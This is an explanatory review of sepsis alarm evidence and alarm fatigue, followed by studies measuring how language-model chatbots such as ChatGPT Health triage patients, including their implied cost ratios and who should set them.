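Earlier trials were too small to show much about whether alarms reduce deaths. Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck (2025), in *The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality*, combined seven randomised trials with 3,409 septic patients. The odds of death were 16% lower with an alarm, but the confidence interval ran from 40% lower to 18% higher. Patients received antibiotics only five minutes sooner on average, so a large effect on deaths would be hard to explain. Ein Alshaeba and colleagues concluded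 that the evidence does not justify recommending screening. Kshatri (2026), in *From AUC to Action*, cites a more favourable analysis of 22 studies in emergency departments, in which deaths were 19% lower.

*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed programs that clinicians used in live care. Three of the four studies that reported fewer deaths were not randomised. One of these three examined a sepsis alarm called TREWS and compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed with patients whose alert went unconfirmed. Clinicians may confirm alerts faster when the case is clear or the ward is quiet, and either could affect survival. In a randomised trial of 598 emergency patients with sepsis, where the alert also went to a pharmacist, patients received antibiotics after 2.3 hours instead of 3.0 and spent more days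 alive and out of hospital.

The trial *sepsis electronic prompting for timely intervention and care for emergency department patients*, listed by Veeva, has enrolled 25,668 emergency patients. It tests alerts sent to nurses, to prescribing clinicians, or to both, and its results should help show who ought to receive the alerts.

### Alarm fatigue

Staff who receive many false alarms may stop responding to true ones. The emergency physician Karin Molander told Scientific American that some sepsis programs are wrong so often that clinicians turn off the alert without acknowledging it. The net benefit formula does not account for this, because it counts a case as caught when the alarm goes off, even if nobody responds.

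At a threshold of 1%, rule A was slightly better than rule B. But suppose staff respond to 90% of rule B's 95 alerts and only 60% of rule A's 319, and ignore the rest at random. Rule B then catches 13.5 of the 20 emergencies on average and rule A catches 11.4, so rule A's lower cut-off leads to more missed emergencies. To catch as many as rule B, rule A needs a response rate at least 79% as high as rule B's.

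A hospital can make this worse by reacting to each missed case. When a patient dies after staff ignored an alert, a review may find that the score was too low for too long and recommend a lower cut-off. Staff then receive more false alarms, respond to fewer alerts and miss more patients, which leads to another review. The hospital can easily overlook this cycle if it records which alerts the program sent but not which ones staff answered.

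Software can produce the same effect without human fatigue. Many hospitals mute repeat alerts for several hours after the first. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC for separate predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53, little better than chance. Patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alert early in their stay, and the mute then blocks the alert that would have come in time.

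It is less clear how fast response rates fall as false alarms increase. In SCREEN, nurses and doctors acknowledged nearly three-quarters of alerts from a crude alarm. But acknowledging takes one click, and only 14% of patients with visible alerts had a lactate test within 12 hours, compared with 10% of those whose alerts were hidden. Ignoring an alert can also be the right decision. Clinicians who dismiss mostly false alerts miss few true cases, so the example, which assumes they dismiss alerts at random, is close to the worst case.

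Giving an alarm better information can reduce how often clinicians dismiss its alerts, without a change of threshold. *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026) reports on two emergency departments that added a language model to their sepsis alarm, COMPOSER, to read the clinical notes when the diagnosis was uncertain. The share of alerts that clinicians answered with "no infection suspected" fell from 25–30% to 18–22%. The time to antibiotics did not change significantly. The study compared two periods and did not count missed cases, so it shows that clinicians agreed with a larger share of alerts but not that they caught more sepsis.

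Hospitals can also have someone check alerts before they reach the ward. Taj and colleagues describe a program at 19 US hospitals that calculated each patient's risk of deterioration every hour and sent high scores to nurses at a remote centre. After an alert, patients had a 16% lower risk of dying within 30 days than similar patients at hospitals that had not yet started the program, or about 3 fewer deaths per 1,000. The hospitals did not start in a random order, so other improvements may explain part of the difference. A hospital with such a team can keep a low cut-off for the first check and a higher one for calling a doctor, but the nurses then receive the false alarms and can tire of them too.

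## Language models that advise people how urgently to seek care

A nurse or doctor can look at the patient before acting on a hospital alarm, but no clinician checks the advice a chatbot gives someone at home with a headache. Chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn to write replies from very large amounts of text. Developers do not normally give these models a treatment threshold or a loss table. But a chatbot that tells some people to go to an emergency department and others to wait still has an implicit threshold, which researchers have begun to measure.

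### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) put 960 questions to it for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 30 clinical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and medical history and the other usually adding vital signs, examination findings and laboratory results. They gave the chatbot each of these 60 case descriptions in 16 variations, which changed the patient's race and sex. Some variations also added an obstacle to getting care or a remark by a relative or friend who played down the symptoms.

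The prompt told the chatbot to choose one of four levels of urgency, even if it would normally ask a question first. Three physicians had set the correct level from clinical guidelines. For half of the vignettes they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. For the other half they settled on one, and Ramaswamy and colleagues report these results:

| Correct level | Vignettes | Answers | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
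|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 8 | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

The chatbot over-triaged 65% of the non-urgent cases and under-triaged 52% of the emergencies. The study's abstract reports the shares of correct answers, 35% and 48%, which are easy to mistake for error rates.

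Ramaswamy and colleagues think the chatbot tended to choose the middle levels, possibly because extreme cases are rare in the text it learned from. Its general level of caution cannot explain both errors, but each boundary on a four-level scale has its own threshold. The chatbot's seemed too low between staying at home and seeing a doctor, and too high between seeing a doctor and going to an emergency department.

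The over-triage is the less worrying error. It was far more common when the vignette gave only symptoms (95%) than when it included test results (34%), and it is harder to reassure someone who has only symptoms to report. A needless appointment also does much less harm than a missed emergency.

In the vignettes with two acceptable levels, the chatbot changed its usual answer in 13.3% of cases when the relative played the symptoms down and in 3.3% when nobody did. Only 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care, so the remark seems to have reduced the consistency of the advice more than its caution. Only 3 of 480 answers fell below the lower acceptable level. In the vignettes with one correct level, the remark had no significant effect.

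The patient's race and sex had no significant effect, but the study was too small to rule out a serious difference by race. The chatbot under-triaged 17.0% of urgent cases with Black patients and 14.3% of those with White patients, and the confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.5 to 7.5.

### Four vignettes about two conditions

The headline figure of 52% depends on very few cases. In the study's peer review file, one of the journal's reviewers pointed out that the 64 emergency answers covered only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of someone short of insulin. The reviewer added that the 16 variations hardly changed the answers, so the researchers had not really run 960 separate tests of the chatbot.

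After an earlier round of comments, Ramaswamy and colleagues had already added four textbook emergencies, each in the same 32 versions.

| Emergency | Under-triaged, with test results | Under-triaged, symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis, tear in the aorta | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

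The chatbot sent the meningitis patient, who had a headache, fever and a stiff neck, to the emergency department every time. Across all six conditions, 33 of its 192 answers (17%) under-triaged the patient. Both the 17% and the 52% depend on which emergencies the researchers chose, so neither estimates how often the chatbot fails in ordinary use.

Ramaswamy and colleagues concluded that the chatbot recognises classic emergencies but misses those in which the danger lies in how the illness is developing. The asthma patient had used an inhaler four times with only partial relief, yet several answers treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. In some of the ketoacidosis answers, the chatbot named the condition and still advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Their conclusion is plausible, but two conditions are too few to establish it. The researchers also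 ran the textbook cases more than two weeks after the others, and OpenAI may have changed the model in between.

A less noticed finding of the study is that the chatbot showed its banner linking to a crisis helpline in only 41 of 224 answers about suicidal thoughts, and whether the banner appeared did not correspond to how serious the scenario was.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Pulse that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that the company continually updates the model.

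### The same cases in four formats

People who describe symptoms to a chatbot do not usually ask for a single-letter answer. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much this matters. Their conclusions changed between versions of the paper.

The first version used 17 scenarios that language models had written under a physician's direction. Five models gave the correct level of urgency in 63.6% of cases in an exam-like format, and in 70.1% when the messages sounded like a patient's and the models could answer freely. In an asthma case, three of the models chose the emergency department in at most 6 of 25 attempts when they had to pick a letter, but recommended it in all 25 when they answered in their own words. The researchers concluded that the failures came from the format, not the models'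 ability.

The October 2026 version tested six models on Ramaswamy and colleagues' own 60 vignettes, and the advantage of natural conversation disappeared. A language model had rewritten the vignettes in a patient's voice without adding or removing facts, and a physician checked every rewrite and had eight replaced.

| Message | Reply | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged, four vignettes |
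|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Letter, explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original wording | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's voice | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's voice | One letter | 84.4% | 21% |

Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew their general claim that natural conversation rescues the models' performance. They also changed "not model capability" in the title to "not only model capability".

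The 50% figure comes largely from how the free-text replies were scored. Two language models, acting as judges, assigned each reply one of the four levels. They were told to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions attached to it. For the patient with ketoacidosis and no test results, a typical reply was to check blood sugar and ketones (acids that build up without insulin) now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or the patient could not check them. The scale has no level for "today", so the judges often scored this as seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. All 48 under-triage scores for emergencies were at that level. When the models being tested had to answer the ketoacidosis message with one letter, they chose the emergency department all 12 times.

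A patient who follows that whole free-text reply goes to the emergency department unless the readings are reassuring, but one who remembers only "be seen today" might book an afternoon appointment. The risk therefore depends on how people act on conditional advice, which the study did not measure. About 60% of all free-text replies gave advice that depended on information the model did not have, and 37% asked the patient a question. In real use the patient could answer, but the test stopped after one reply.

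Part of the disagreement is about the correct answer. Performance on the asthma case without test results was poor in every format, and 28 of ChatGPT Health's 33 under-triaged answers were about asthma. A physician on Fraile Navarro's team disagreed that the emergency department was the only defensible advice for someone who could still speak in full sentences, and rated 20 of 23 sampled replies as clinically safe. This is one clinician's view of a small sample, and the guidelines behind the original scoring do support emergency care.

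Fraile Navarro and colleagues had no access to ChatGPT Health, so they compared their results with its published answers to the same four vignettes in their basic form. It under-triaged one of the four. They acknowledge that the models wrote a new reply in each format, so the study cannot separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it. Their results show that an under-triage rate means little unless the reader knows which format was used to measure it.

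### Working out a model's cost ratio

Two models that agree about how ill a patient is can still give different advice if they weigh missed emergencies and needless visits differently. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, measured this weighting using Ramaswamy and colleagues' vignettes. They tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each with three settings for how much it reasons before answering. Their method has three steps:

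1. Describe the patient and ask only for the probability that the patient needs emergency care now.
2. In a separate conversation, give the same description and ask whether the patient should go to the emergency department, yes or no.
3. Over all the cases, find the probability threshold that best reproduces the yes and no answers, and convert it into a cost ratio.

Suppose a model gives five patients a 2%, 6%, 14%, 35% and 80% chance of needing emergency care, and advises the last three to go to hospital. Its threshold is between 6% and 14%. If it is 10%, the model is acting as if a missed emergency were 9 times as bad as a needless visit. If it advised only the last patient to go, its threshold might be 60%, and it would be acting as if a needless visit were worse than a missed emergency.

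Models' answers do not switch cleanly from no to yes at a single probability, so Yamin and colleagues fitted a logistic curve relating the stated probability to the chance of a yes. One threshold per model generally reproduced 80 to 100% of its decisions. The implied ratio is therefore a fair summary of how a model behaves, even if nothing inside the model corresponds to it.

All the models ranked patients well, with AUCs between 0.95 and 0.99 in the main comparison. But the 64 emergencies were again the asthma and ketoacidosis cases, in 16 variations of each of four vignettes. When emergencies also included cases where the physicians were unsure between the top two levels, there were 640 of them, and the AUCs fell to between 0.88 and 0.94.

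The models' decisions differed much more than their rankings. With no instructions about priorities, the newer models caught 94 to 100% of the emergencies and needlessly sent 12 to 28% of the other patients to hospital. ChatGPT Health had caught 48% of the emergencies and needlessly sent about 10% of the others. The implied ratios ranged from moderately to strongly cautious, and they changed when the same model reasoned for longer. A person choosing between these chatbots could not have known about these differences in advance.

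*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, another benchmark, also found large differences between chatbots in their answers to questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4 of 50 answers to high-risk scenarios, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. Their over-triage rates were nearly the same, at 5 to 7% of all answers, so ChatGPT-5.5 did not under-triage less often simply by sending more people to hospital.

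### Telling a model which ratio to use

Yamin and colleagues then stated the cost ratio in the question. In one version, they told the model that a missed emergency had a cost of 10 and an unnecessary visit a cost of 1, and asked for the decision with the lowest expected cost. They tried seven ratios, from 1:100 to 100:1.

Much of the attention has gone to GPT-5-mini, which OpenAI reportedly used in ChatGPT Health at the time of the test. With a ratio of 5 to 1 or 10 to 1, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, and needless referrals did not increase. Under the broader definition of an emergency, the share rose by roughly 30%, and needless referrals increased slightly. Yamin and colleagues conclude that an unstated preference against referring too many people explains much of the reported under-triage.

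Stating a ratio did not work equally well for every model:

| Model | Response to the stated ratio |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Followed it closely, even with minimal reasoning |
| GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models, with reasoning | Followed it closely over most of the range |
| GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models, without reasoning | Hardly changed, and stayed cautious whatever the instruction |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 | Moved in the right direction but too little, especially at extreme ratios |

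Replacing the costs with the matching probability threshold, such as 9% for a ratio of 10 to 1, gave similar results. A clinic therefore cannot assume that a model will follow a 10 to 1 ratio written in its instructions. It could instead ask the model only for a probability and have ordinary software compare that with a threshold, though it would still be relying on the model's probability.

### What the cost ratio does not explain

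On the main set of cases, GPT-5-mini caught many more emergencies without raising more false alarms. If its only fault had been the wrong threshold, false alarms should have increased too, so something else must also have been wrong. Yamin and colleagues found the same gap in a different comparison, where ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities should have allowed at the same rate of needless referrals.

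The chatbot may not have applied any single ratio consistently. The answer format could also have contributed, because ChatGPT Health had to choose between four levels while the later models answered yes or no. OpenAI has not published the instructions and safeguards it added to the model, so researchers cannot test whether those made a difference.

The implied ratio also depends on the model's own probabilities, and most of the models were poorly calibrated. If a model overstates every risk, as a sepsis score can, its ratio may seem reckless when it is in effect cautious.

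Yamin and colleagues propose setting the cut-off from local cases, which is also the remedy for a sepsis score. Clinicians choose a ratio and review a modest number of cases, and a program finds the cut-off with the lowest total loss. This works as long as the model keeps ranking patients well and the link between its probabilities and the real risk stays the same.

Emergencies are also far more common in vignettes than in ordinary life, making up one in nine cases in the main analysis. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 people who consult a chatbot have an emergency, and that the chatbot catches all 10 but needlessly sends 12% of the others to hospital. That is 119 needless visits, or about 12 for each emergency. By the net benefit calculation, a health service with a ratio of 5 to 1 would do better if the chatbot sent nobody. Ordinary users probably have milder problems than the patients in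 the vignettes, so the real false alarm rate may be lower, but a test on vignettes cannot show by how much.

### What patients do not mention

Yamin and colleagues gave the models all the necessary information in one message. Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues argue in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) that this hides the main danger. In their hypothetical example, a 41-year-old woman tells a chatbot that she has had a headache since yesterday. She does not mention that it peaked within seconds, and the chatbot does not ask. It suggests a tension headache or migraine and recommends routine follow-up, although she may have a subarachnoid haemorrhage.

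It is a mistake for a chatbot to treat a symptom the patient hasn't mentioned as one the patient has denied. Suppose a patient with a headache has a 3% chance of a bleed, and the headache starts suddenly in 80% of people with a bleed and 10% of people without one. If a doctor asks and the patient says it did not start suddenly, the chance falls to 0.7%. If nobody asks, and only half of the people with a sudden headache mention it unprompted, the patient's silence lowers the chance only to 1.9%. A chatbot that treats this silence as a denial underestimates the risk by almost two-thirds.

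Sivanathan and colleagues describe Auger and Scott's test of models on 1,000 simulated headache consultations. With a complete history, the models identified the correct diagnosis 97.5% of the time. When the researchers removed 80% of the information, the share of cases that a model identified as not yet decidable rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%. The models also did not list more possible diagnoses as the histories became less complete. Some of Sivanathan's co-authors work for the company Atman Labs, and the article argues a case, so it gives more space to failures than to successes.

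Asking questions helps only if the questions are good. *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) built conversations from the records of 4,041 emergency department visits. One language model played the triage clinician, and another played the patient and revealed facts only from that patient's record. Every model had learned about 19% of what the patient could have told it after two rounds of questions, and about 53% after six. The models then diverged, and after ten rounds they had learned 58% to 68% overall, but only 43% to 57% of the information about past illnesses and medicines. Models that mixed specific questions about symptoms with open ones tended to learn more.

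A triage nurse does not need every fact either, and the most useful ones tend to come out early. Even so, when the models read a completed conversation and predicted the Emergency Severity Index level that the hospital had recorded, they chose a less urgent level in 34 to 62% of cases. GPT-5.6 did so in 37% and Claude Fable 5 in 41%, though these two made large errors less often than several of the smaller models. These rates are not comparable with the 3.3% that Sax and colleagues found among nurses, because Zhu and colleagues treated the recorded level as correct. Some of the errors also concern expected workload, which the index's lower levels measure, rather than danger.

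Real messages are harder still to label. In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026), Zhou and Li used 300 messages that people had sent to an online medical service. A language model labelled them first, and the researchers then changed 38% of its labels. The best of six small or inexpensive models scored 0.475 out of 1 on a measure that weights every level of urgency equally. Zhou and Li concluded that such models can help staff prioritise messages but should not route them without human review.

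### Confident mistakes

One possible safeguard is to pass a case to a clinician whenever the model is unsure, but this works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. Zhu and colleagues compared each model's confidence when it was correct with its confidence when it severely under-triaged a patient, meaning it placed someone from the two most urgent levels in one of the two least urgent. Most models with enough of these errors to compare were about as confident, or more confident, when they made them. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident, so the safeguard may become more useful as models improve.

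ChatGPT Health's confidence in the January test averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones. The small gap arose because some vignettes were easier than others. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that confidence did not predict whether an answer to a given vignette was correct.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Haredasht and colleagues, cited by Sivanathan and colleagues) compared language models' advice with specialists' judgements on 4,249 management decisions. The advice could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, and 76.6% of the errors were failures to recommend something the patient needed. These omissions may be the hardest errors for patients to notice, because there is no strange recommendation to question. The study measured potential harm from medical advice in general, so it does not give a rate for triage.

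### When people use the chatbot themselves

A chatbot can do well in every test of this kind and still fail to help its users. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial by Bean and colleagues (2026) with 1,298 members of the public, which Sivanathan and colleagues summarise. Three language models working alone identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of the medical scenarios. People who consulted the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5%, and did no better than a control group without a model.

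The problem was partly that people left out details, but the models also often named the correct condition without making sure that the person used it in their final decision. The trial used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are now several generations old. Newer models may ask better questions, but more medical knowledge will not necessarily make them better at getting people to act on their answers.

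Better questioning seems possible. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a randomised study of 13,917 people in which chatbots that interviewed the user systematically before suggesting a diagnosis did better than ones that let the user lead. But they also cite an experiment in which simply prompting a model to ask more questions lowered its diagnostic accuracy by up to 11.3%.

### Who should set the ratio

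Every chatbot that gives this advice behaves as if it had a cost ratio, though developers often leave it unstated, and the choice of ratio can determine which model scores best. In *IyawoBench v2.0*, Gabriel and Olawuyi (2026) tested three models on 200 invented fever patients, based on statistics from Nigerian health centres, and scored them with three cost tables. Both authors work for Iyawo Health, which sells such a system.

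| Priority in the cost table | Lowest average cost | Next lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Catching emergencies | Sending everyone to hospital immediately (0.70) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.91) |
| Sparing crowded hospitals | Llama 3.1 8B (1.31) | Sending everyone to hospital the same day (1.33) |
| Balance between the two | Llama 3.3 70B (1.86) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (1.91) |

Llama 3.1 8B came first in the second row even though it referred 77 of the 100 emergencies for same-day instead of immediate care. In two of the three rows, a rule that ignores the patient came first or nearly first. Half the invented patients had emergencies, which makes referring everyone look better than it would in a real clinic. Someone still has to choose the table, and there are four obvious candidates.

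**The user** has the most at stake, and a chatbot, unlike an emergency department, has time to ask about preferences. But someone who is afraid of wasting a doctor's time may choose a low ratio without picturing what a missed bleed would mean. Users also have little reason to consider the people they would delay in a crowded waiting room. They are better placed to describe their circumstances than to choose the ratio. Living alone or hours from a hospital raises the benefit of going early, and an unaffordable bill raises the harm of a needless visit. Ramaswamy and colleagues treated an obstacle to care as something that should not change the advice, but it can reasonably change the threshold, as a full ward can.

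Clinicians can set the ratio when a hospital or telephone service runs the chatbot. They know how full the department is, and they can review local cases to find the right cut-off. Nobody does this for people who use a general chatbot.

Developers set a ratio whether they intend to or not, because training and instructions determine how a model behaves. A company may face a lawsuit over a missed emergency but pays nothing for a full waiting room. This would push it towards too much caution, much as fear of lawsuits does to doctors. The ChatGPT Health results suggest too little caution instead, so its level of caution may have been an accident. Yamin and colleagues recommend that a chatbot ask for the user's priorities or use a cautious default that its developer has stated openly.

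**Regulators** can consider everyone affected, including patients who never use a chatbot. However, a single national ratio would suit neither a remote village nor a crowded city, and like a guideline with one threshold, it would ignore differences in how patients value outcomes. A regulator could instead set a minimum ratio and require developers to publish their default and test whether the model follows other ratios.

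A sensible division of responsibility would let the regulator set that minimum, the developer publish and test the default, and a health service choose a higher ratio for its own patients. Users would describe their circumstances and could always ask for more caution. Letting them ask for less is harder to justify when the chatbot has not checked whether they left out relevant facts.

Any such arrangement needs regular testing, because developers can change a model without telling its users. By July 2026, the public could no longer use the version of ChatGPT Health that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested in January.
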